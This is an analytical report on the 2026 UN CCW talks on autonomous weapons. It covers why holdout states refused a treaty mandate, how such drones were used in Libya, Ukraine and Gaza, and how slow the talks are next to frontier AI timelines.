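
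Square brackets, which mark words that delegates have not agreed on, work in a similar way once a text exists. Any delegation can bracket a phrase or propose an alternative, but removing the brackets takes everyone's agreement. A government can therefore weaken a text phrase by phrase without opposing it as a whole. Friday's talks went much like this. The Straits Times reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, and that by evening one diplomat saw positions converging while another called them "very, very entrenched".

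Delegates in this situation usually settle on wording that each side can interpret in its own way. In 2023 they chose "without prejudging its nature", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* criticized the wording at the time as meant "to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". In November 2026 they left the instrument's legal force similarly ambiguous, which postpones the main dispute to the next meeting, where the consensus rule will apply again.

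The side less willing to leave with nothing gave way first. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had co-sponsored the one-year plan, said on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had softened their positions in the final hours for the same reason. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates could not check this in the middle of the night, and if they believed it, they had no reason to keep asking Russia to agree.

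Suppose the possible results, from weakest to strongest, were no mandate, an instrument of undecided legal force, a negotiated instrument and a negotiated protocol. Supporters of a treaty preferred any of the last three to no mandate. Russia, as far as anyone could tell, preferred no mandate to either negotiated result. The instrument of undecided legal force was therefore the only result both sides preferred to no mandate, whether the treaty had 60 supporters or 127. Under the consensus rule, more support changes the outcome only if it changes what an objector will accept or gives supporters a better alternative. The weekend before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. Had one been ready, supporters could have threatened more credibly to reject a weak mandate.

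Løvold overstates the American success in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The United States had asked for a five-year mandate and a text that was non-binding from the outset. It got a two-year mandate that left open whether the text would be binding. Both governments could veto what they disliked, but they could not dictate the result because the supporters of a treaty had vetoes as well.

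### The odds of 128 acceptances

A simple calculation seems to explain why so many states rarely agree on anything strong. Suppose that each of the 128 parties accepts a given text with probability 0.99, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.276,$$

or about 28%. On average 1.28 states would object, and one is enough. For an even chance of success, each state would have to accept with a probability of about 99.5%. Among twenty states that each accept with probability 0.99, the chance of unanimity rises to 82%, which looks like a good argument for negotiating in a small group.

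The model is misleading as a description of Geneva because it treats objections as random events that could come from any delegation, when the main objectors were few and well known. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in 2018 and 2021, and The Express Tribune names the same three in 2026. A better model would give nearly every party a probability of accepting close to 1 and a few parties a low one. If 127 states were certain to accept a treaty mandate and Russia had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of consensus would be 5%. Removing a hundred of the willing states would not change that. The chance that everyone accepts can't exceed the chance that the least willing participant does, so a smaller forum helps only if the likely objectors are outside it.

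Governments also watch one another before they decide, and while Russia is objecting loudly, a government with milder doubts can keep quiet and avoid the blame. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United States and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Nobody can say how many of these states would have used their own veto if Russia had given way at 2 am, so Russia may not have been the only obstacle to a treaty mandate.

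The calculation also assumes a fixed text, but delegates rewrite theirs until nobody objects, and they reached agreement in both September and November. Counting failed meetings would therefore understate the effect of the consensus rule, because much of that effect is the loss of wording that delegates remove to avoid failure.

### Progress or delay?

ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, was hopeful.

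Comparing the new mandate with the 2023 one gives this some support. The parties have now endorsed a set of elements for a possible agreement and asked the expert group for the agreement itself. The group has two years instead of three. It must also address whether the result should be a binding protocol, a question everyone could avoid under the earlier mandate. As Meyer feared, supporters might have lost all of this if the talks had collapsed on Friday night.

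Campaigners compared the result with what most states had wanted that week. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Their complaint about delay is well founded, because the group already had three years to formulate elements, lost several of the strongest ones in the final days, and still follows the same procedure.

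On 21 November the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it thought the overwhelming support for one sent a strong signal. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act now to keep meaningful human control over force. Its working paper for the conference had already argued, according to 日本時事新聞, that the September elements mostly confirm general principles of humanitarian law, because the expert group could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict.

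The ICRC wants negotiators to take up two bans that are missing from the elements, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second had wide support in the expert group but did not reach the final text. At about 3.30 am, the delegates struck out "prohibitions and restrictions", the words that would have given supporters the strongest basis for insisting on either ban in 2027. The group can still discuss both bans, because its mandate allows it to consider whether the law needs developing, but any state may answer that it does not.

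## Why do the holdout states refuse?

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons make four arguments: existing humanitarian law is enough, the weapons may spare civilians, it is too early to define them, and rivals would not follow the rules. Most opponents use more than one of these. In Geneva, they seldom mention the military advantage they expect from the weapons.

The holdouts are a small group of states with large armies. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided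 in 2024.

### What the governments say

Russia has explained its refusal the least. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Russia, the United States and Israel all argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia announced no position before the November conference, where it objected to the word "negotiate" even after the promise of binding rules had been removed from the draft. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, whereas American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The Guardian's story contained no Russian response, according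 to Bot Mutiny's summary of it, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The American position has changed with the presidency, although no administration since 2018 has supported a binding treaty. The first Trump administration called even a code of conduct premature. Klare traced this refusal partly to senior officials' belief that the United States needed to lead in AI and robotics to compete with China and Russia. The Biden administration was more open to voluntary rules. It launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and in 2024 it voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). It also signed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul that year.

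The second Trump administration voted against both resolutions when they came back in 2025. It says it wants guidelines, and largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls. A senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said the American position had hardened in the six months before September 2026. The United States had formally asked at least six governments to support its view of the draft text. One diplomat took this lobbying as a sign that it wanted the talks to reach consensus, and it joined the consensus that week.

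Israel emphasises the potential benefits of autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that these weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations".

India has concentrated on scope. Le Poidevin lists it with Russia and Türkiye among the supporters of the American preference for guidelines. In the expert group, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They feared that a definition without "identify" would include guided missiles. India and Israel also asked whether a requirement of human control would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use. The September text is favourable to India on both points, because it contains the three-part definition and no longer refers to design.

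Britain has moved further than the other governments in this group. In 2021 it opposed any binding restriction. By November 2026 it was proposing, with France and Germany, that states negotiate an instrument but leave open whether it would be legally binding, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters. Britain did not join the fifty states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

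France and Germany joined that call, but a month later the Guardian listed them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as governments that wanted a non-binding agreement. These reports are hard to reconcile unless some governments support negotiations without being sure they want a treaty. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, had warned that the public debate looks like a choice for or against a treaty because states rarely explain their positions in detail. Campaign counts can also hide these differences by grouping cautious supporters with committed ones.

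### China's conditional support

China says it wants a binding treaty, but not yet. In 2018 it was one of about two dozen states that wanted a legal ban on using fully autonomous weapons. In 2024 it supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and in October 2025 it repeated that states must first agree on what the weapons are and which to regulate. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out this history in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

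Like most governments in the talks, China favours the two-tier approach, but its ban would be very narrow. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit a weapon only if it has all five of these traits:

- it is lethal
- it is fully autonomous, so that no person can intervene
- nobody can terminate it once it is running
- its effects are indiscriminate
- it evolves in ways that people do not control

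China's test would ban an autonomous weapon only if it met every criterion. A drone that hunts people on its own would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it, or if its software stayed the same after launch. The test also requires indiscriminate effects. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the ban would cover only weapons that no state may lawfully use today. Under the expert group's December 2025 draft, by contrast, a single serious defect was enough to make a weapon unlawful.

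China would regulate everything else by requiring "appropriate" human involvement, which Mako thinks would let a person supervise a weapon without approving each attack. He calls this a comfortable position with little risk, because China can speak up for humanitarian principles while its army continues to develop supervised autonomous weapons. Georgetown University researchers, whose work Hiebert describes, studied thousands of the army's procurement requests since 2022 and found prototypes of AI for identifying and striking targets.

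A government that sincerely wanted a treaty might also insist on definitions first, since the definition determines which weapons it gives up. Until September 2026, nobody could easily tell whether a government insisting on this wanted a treaty or was stalling. The expert group then agreed on a definition, which met at least part of China's condition.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November that China, Iran, and European and NATO states had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. If so, China kept to its stated position once states had settled the definition, and Mako's forecast in March that its stance would hardly change may have been too pessimistic. But the evidence is thin, because it is a second-hand paraphrase that covers many governments at once and does not separate support from willingness. China could also express willingness that week with little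 risk of having to follow through, because Russia was blocking the protocol. A better test will come in 2027, when delegates discuss which weapons to prohibit and China has to defend its five traits or drop some of them.

### Does existing law suffice?

Humanitarian law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever technology they use. No army may use a weapon that makes these duties impossible to meet. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, must also review the legality of new weapons. On this view, a treaty repeating these duties would add nothing, and it could do damage if governments outside it claimed that the duties bind only signatories.

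Governments disagree about what existing law requires of people. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it implicitly requires human control and judgement, while the United States regards these as useful guidance for complying with the law. A commander's use of a weapon could therefore satisfy the American reading and violate the Austrian one. Legal reviews cannot settle this disagreement, because each government conducts its own and the major powers disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

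I find this reply convincing as a case for clarification, which a binding treaty could provide.

 The September elements did not provide it, since Türkiye could still say that they set no new legal standard.

### Would the weapons spare civilians?

A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could be fatal. A machine can wait, since its owner loses only money if the enemy destroys it, and engineers can program it to break off an attack when its sensors detect a civilian vehicle. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, more civilians would die if the weapons were banned.

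This is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but the two-tier approach would let armies keep those that spared civilians. The claim also needs evidence from testing and combat. A lower error rate alone would not prove it, because total harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the average civilian harm in each. If autonomy halved the harm per attack but made attacks cheap enough to triple their number, civilians would suffer 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as much harm.

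### Is it too early to define them?

In 2025 delegates were still arguing over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the definition. Most states wanted to remove it, because they feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects without killing anyone. A government that commits itself before such disputes are settled cannot be sure whether it is giving up an experimental drone or a missile its navy has used for decades.

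Bruun and colleagues see vested interests behind the technical arguments, since each word of a definition widens or narrows the range of weapons that a future agreement would cover. It makes sense to settle definitions during negotiations, because a government will accept a broader definition if the rules attached to it are milder. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within fifteen months.

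After the expert group agreed on its definition in September 2026, the United States and Russia still opposed a treaty mandate. The lack of a definition was therefore probably not their main reason, though it may have been a real concern for India.

### Would rivals comply?

Delegates make this argument less often in public, but it may be the most important of the four. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Suppose two rival states each value arming alone at 4 points, mutual restraint at 3, both arming at 2, and restraint while the other arms at 1. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by arming, because it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. Both therefore arm and get 2 points, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

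Autonomous weapons fit this model well. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical because the difference is in their software, and the CCW has no inspection system. The fear of complying alone also has a recent precedent. Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that European countries had withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats.

Yet a government that worried only about cheating could ask for inspections, or accept a treaty on condition that its rivals joined too. The United States instead asked for a non-binding text, which offers even less protection against a rival that cheats. The dilemma is also a weaker argument against banning the weapons in the first tier. States may not use indiscriminate weapons even if their enemies do, so a ban would take away no lawful advantage. It is a much stronger argument against strict limits on weapons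 that work well.

### The vote against "a global governance regime"

In November 2025 the United States gave a reason for refusal that none of these replies can answer. The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, passed a resolution about AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but this time it voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It voted no again in December, when the full Assembly adopted the text by 167 votes to 5.

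The resolution did not limit any weapons, and its main practical result was a plan for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. The American delegation objected to where such talks might lead, warning of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

The four arguments about autonomous weapons concern what armies may do with them, and a careful text could in principle answer each one by clarifying the law, protecting weapons that spare civilians, narrowing a definition or adding inspections. The American warning was about who governs AI, and better drafting cannot satisfy a government that does not want an international body in that role. This objection does not depend on AI being in a weapon, and it would apply more directly to a frontier AI treaty, which might limit how companies build the technology, than to three days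 of talks about its military uses.

Klare links the vote to President Trump's call for American "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and to the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls threaten its work. On the same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command that urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control. More states withheld support from that resolution, which passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

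But the objection has limits. In 2026 the United States joined consensus in Geneva on both the September elements and the November mandate. It also said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the review conference. The administration may therefore be willing to make a deal with one rival even though it dislikes global institutions.

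### The consensus rule or state interest?

Campaigners often blame the consensus rule for the stall, and the clear majority in November for a protocol supports their view. If the rule was the main cause, the majority should get its way wherever opponents have no veto, and governments with mild objections should go along with it.

If state interest is the main reason the holdout states refuse, we would expect them to refuse in every forum, even where they cannot block the text and it would not bind them. We would also expect them to let the CCW adopt rules on weapons they do not need.

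| Situation | Expected if the rule is the cause | Expected if interest is the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly votes, with no veto | Opponents drop their objections or abstain | The same states vote no | The United States, Russia and Israel voted no in 2025 and 2026 |
| A voluntary declaration, with no veto over others | Most holdouts sign | Holdouts stay out | The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not sign in February 2026 |
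| CCW talks on a weapon that armies do not rely on | Talks still stall easily | States agree | The parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 |
| Talks outside the CCW on weapons that armies do rely on | Supporters get a treaty | Major users stay outside it | Supporters banned landmines and cluster munitions without the United States or Russia |

The General Assembly votes are the clearest evidence that the holdout states refuse even where they have no veto. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with China among the seven abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" by 163 votes to 5 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no, even though they could not stop the resolution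 and isolated themselves by opposing it.

These votes are partly tied to the Geneva talks, since the resolutions were addressed to the CCW and a yes vote would have weakened a government's case there. The voluntary declaration from a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI is a cleaner test, because it created no obligations that a government would need a veto to avoid. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, Hiebert reports. China had endorsed the statement at the first summit in 2023 but declined the one in 2024, which the United States signed. Neither country signed in 2026.

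The low number of signatures also casts some doubt on the majority's commitment. Fifty participants did not sign the text even though it was voluntary, though some may have had reasons unrelated to its content. A government can vote for treaty talks in New York knowing that Russia will probably block them in Geneva, so some of the 163 states that voted in favor may not join a treaty.

The rule probably matters more for governments with milder objections, which can keep quiet while Russia blocks a treaty. India, for example, neither voted no nor abstained in December 2025, although in Geneva it supported the American preference for guidelines. South Korea refused even a political declaration in 2018 but later sponsored the resolution on military AI with the Netherlands.

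State interests can also change. The United States switched its vote from yes to no within a year, under the same voting rules and with much the same military needs. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change to the new administration, rising geopolitical tension and the wording of the resolution on autonomous weapons. How a state defines its interests depends partly on who governs it, so a holdout can change its position, as Britain partly did.

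The consensus rule explains why supporters have no treaty of their own, but not why the strongest military powers would refuse to join one. If the parties had decided by vote in November 2026, they would probably have opened negotiations on a protocol, but the United States and Russia would probably have stayed out of it. If the consensus rule had remained but those two countries had wanted a protocol, the remaining doubters would have had to block it alone, which few had been willing to do in public.

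## How fast did the weapons spread while diplomats talked?

When the expert group first met in 2017, armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles. By September 2026, when the group finished its work, both sides in the war in Ukraine were using large numbers of drones that could complete an attack without a radio link. An operator usually still chose the target, but in July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians after apparently making the final choice of target itself.

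The evidence varies in quality. Official statements usually come from governments with a stake in the war. Investigations rely on documents, wreckage or witnesses that reporters or UN experts have examined. Manufacturers make claims to sell their weapons, so those claims are unreliable until someone tests them. Some of the best-known cases depend on inference from a weapon's parts or behaviour.

| When | Reported use | Evidence | In Geneva |
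|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Kargu-2 drones attack retreating forces in Libya, possibly without an operator | Investigation for the attack, inference for the autonomy | The group meets for five days that year |
| From October 2023 | Israel uses software that recommends targets in Gaza | Investigation based on unnamed officers | The group receives its "elements" mandate in November |
| By 2025 | Drones in Ukraine keep steering towards a chosen target after losing contact | Official statements and manufacturers' claims | Delegates argue over the rolling text |
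| February 2026 | US forces use a general-purpose AI model in operations in Iran | Investigation by journalists | A session opens days later |
| 6 July 2026 | A Russian drone kills three people in Zaporizhzhia after apparently choosing its final target | Investigation relying on Ukrainian officials | The last session is eight weeks away |
| July 2026 | Ukraine says it is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets | Official statement | The same |
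| 2–3 December 2026 | Russia strikes Kyiv with drones that detect targets using AI | Official statements and inference | The parties agreed on two more years of talks eleven days earlier |

### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 the UN panel of experts on Libya described fighting from a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

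The panel did not establish that a machine had decided to kill a person, though many news stories presented this as the first such case. It described what the drone could do, but did not show which mode its users had selected or confirm that anyone had died in an autonomous attack. Wreckage could not show whether an attack was autonomous, because the same quadcopter can fly under manual control. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's autonomous features, but after the report came out, its chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The case is good evidence that such a drone had reached a war by 2020, but only weak evidence that it chose its own targets there.

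### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming is the main reason armies in Ukraine want more autonomy. An operator flying an attack drone by video may lose the picture just before impact, because a jammer protects the target or a hill blocks the signal. With final-stage guidance, the operator marks an object on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer then tracks the object by camera and steers towards it, even if it moves. Because a person has chosen the target, this use falls outside the definition that the expert group adopted in September 2026.

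The parts a weapon needs to navigate by camera are cheap. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by a Ukrainian research group and a technology publication, compares three generations of this equipment. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk missiles already matched images of the ground with stored pictures. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does this with a unit that weighs about 20 kg and contains an Intel 386 processor. Newer Russian drones can use a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card, or a Chinese equivalent. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) puts the price at about $100.

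Figures for the guidance itself are patchier. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but if it is roughly right, armies have a very strong incentive to adopt the guidance. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100. Without guidance, at a hit rate of 15%, an army spends 500 / 0.15, or about $3,300, per hit. With guidance, at 75%, it spends 600 / 0.75, or $800.

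The software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year. Its announcement does not show how many kits soldiers used or how well they worked.

In July 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to 20–30 minutes, according to *CIA Director* (Dubovyk, 2026). Even if the figure is accurate, it does not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of using so many drones, or show that any of them chose a target.

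### When the drone chooses the target

The best-documented case is the attack of 6 July 2026 on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think Russian operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station. As it approached, they believe, the drone was to use its training to pick the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The blast killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

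Several findings suggest that no operator was steering. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. A drone that only used its camera to navigate to a fixed point would also need no antenna, so these findings don't show that the drone selected its own targets. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. The strongest evidence of target selection is the software. Ukrainian experts said they could read it because the module was not encrypted, and that it listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

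*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) says experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That caution is appropriate. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The case therefore depends heavily on officials of a country at war, though the physical evidence fits their account.

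Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian tests by late August.

Russia has since sent jet-powered drones with AI target detection against Kyiv. Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, on how the drones respond to jamming. He says the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target while it has fuel, and another program makes it strike anywhere. On 3 December one of the jet drones hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people, but the report does not establish whether its software selected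 the building, an operator had programmed it in, or jamming had sent the drone off course.

Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet drones used against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and inferred from the pattern of attacks that Russia was using the city to calibrate its guidance systems. This is plausible, since Russia would gain less from flying by day if it only wanted to get drones past the defences, but an aim of terrorising civilians would also explain the timing.

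None of this amounts to general use. On 21 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had appeared "in some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out. Activists have an interest in warning that the weapons have arrived, which makes their caution more credible. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September report by a Ukrainian news agency, also found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

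The change since 2025 is nevertheless real. In May 2025, Minor judged from public information in *Code and Conflict* that people were still selecting targets for drones with advertised autonomous features. By August 2026, Minor's organisation, Stop Killer Robots, said in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, "for example in Ukraine".

Some accounts make the spread look wider by counting ordinary drones. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes the growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Its examples include strikes in Sudan that reportedly killed 19 people in one weekend, ten of them children. The article doesn't indicate that those drones chose their targets, and a remotely piloted drone can kill just as many people.

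### Gaza and the software that recommends targets

Two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, come up often in debates about autonomous weapons, but neither fires weapons. The journalist Yuval Abraham described both in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with mostly unnamed current and former Israeli intelligence officers. The Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender reportedly uses surveillance data about people in Gaza to rate how likely each is to belong to an armed group.

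According to Abraham's April 2024 article, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Abraham's investigation is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it against the military's records.

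Under most definitions, systems like Lavender are decision-support systems, and the September 2026 definition covers only weapons that can work without an operator's intervention. Lavender may identify a person, but an officer approves the attack and someone else carries it out. The approval counts as an intervention even if it takes only 20 seconds. The Geneva talks therefore do not clearly cover the most heavily criticised military use of AI of the past three years, and a protocol built on that definition might not apply to it.

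Minor argues that when an officer only nominally approves a machine-generated list, the resulting strike differs little from one by an autonomous weapon outside meaningful human control. Molfar and AIN describe 2025 work by SIPRI researchers on how approval can become nominal. People tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, and when recommendations come faster, they have less time to check each one. In the extreme case, the officer only presses a button. This is a good argument for regulating such software, but it is less clear that the same treaty should cover it. A treaty can limit where a drone flies and what it attacks, but for Lavender it would have to set how much evidence an officer must examine before approving a name. Armies also need to decide this when human analysts draw up the list.

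General-purpose AI is now used in the same part of warfare. Hiebert cites Wall Street Journal and Axios reports that American forces relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model, during operations in Iran in early 2026. They used it within Maven, a military decision-making platform, for tasks that included assessing intelligence and planning strikes. Claude reportedly also had a key role in the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. These reports concern planning software and do not show that Claude controlled a weapon.

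### How use in war changes the negotiations

Once armies use a weapon, they have a reason to resist limits on it. A strict limit on self-targeting drones could soon take away a weapon that soldiers rely on, which the ban on blinding lasers did not do. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* frames the question as how a country at war should balance survival against ethics. A government in that position will want to know how much a treaty would weaken it at the front. Russia has its own reasons to resist. A drone that finds its own targets doesn't have to stay in touch with an operator. Molfar and AIN point out that attacking moving targets far behind the front normally requires a satellite network such as Starlink, or a chain of relays, to maintain that contact.

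Companies also gain a stake in military AI. Minor notes that new firms have gone to Ukraine to test their products and that some technology companies have dropped policies against military uses of their AI.

But the United States, Russia and Israel rejected a treaty in 2018, before the Libyan case and before self-steering drones were common, so deployment of these weapons does not explain the original refusal to negotiate. It more likely makes governments with mild doubts harder to persuade, because they can now see what they would give up.

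Using these weapons in war also changes what people consider normal, often in small steps. Once a drone is allowed to finish an attack on a tank that an operator has marked, letting it find the same tank again after losing sight of it seems a small extension, as does then letting it attack a similar tank nearby. Molfar and AIN argue that the hardware and software for the last step already exist. There may never be an obvious moment when other governments feel they have to object.

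Sympathy for Ukraine may have slowed diplomats further. Chesterman asserts that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they supported its cause against Russia. He compares this with international lawyers who defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", an argument Russia later cited in its purported annexation of Crimea. If the comparison holds, governments that excuse a practice by an ally will find it harder to object when an adversary does the same.

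The claim is plausible but hard to test. Governments may have said nothing about Ukraine's drones before 2026 because operators were apparently still choosing the targets, which left less to object to. The Crimean tests will be better evidence. Governments that condemn Russia for Zaporizhzhia but say nothing about similar Ukrainian systems would be behaving as Chesterman describes, unless they object only to attacks on civilian targets.

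Finally, battlefield evidence can make rules more precise. The September definition, as the chair reads it, depends on whether people choose a particular target or only describe a category. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, Russian operators seem to have done both, by choosing the gas station and leaving the choice of tank to the drone. The definition doesn't make clear whether the target was the station or the tank. Delegates could settle that in 2027 by saying how large an area an operator may designate before the weapon counts as choosing what to hit.

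Beskrestnov's account of jammed drones suggests another possible rule, requiring a weapon to abort or disable itself when it can no longer find its assigned target. The December 2025 draft already contained similar measures, but only as recommendations. Negotiators might want to make them mandatory, because a drone could otherwise keep hunting until its fuel runs out.

However, better evidence does not guarantee better text. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August 2026, a week before the expert group's last session, and delegates still removed several safeguards from the text. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Hiebert quotes, had warned in February that the negotiations risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

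### Frontier AI and the 2028 deadline

The timetable looks slower still compared with forecasts for frontier AI. Even if the expert group delivers a favourable report in 2028, the parties would then have to adopt a protocol and governments would have to ratify it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, six days before the review conference opened. All the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, frontier AI talks on the Geneva timetable could easily produce their first report when the systems they were meant to govern already existed.

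Other forecasters expect far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) answered 2047. The panel responded in April and May, about half a year before the AI Futures Project's update, and forecast a different milestone, but the gap of some twenty years is too large for the difference in wording to explain much of it.

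If the experts' median date is right, diplomats could finish the current mandate and complete ten more of the same length before 2050. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, they might not finish the current one in time. Governments can see the risk in copying the Geneva schedule without deciding which forecast is correct, because they can amend an early treaty, whereas a late one may require persuading states and companies to give up systems they already use.

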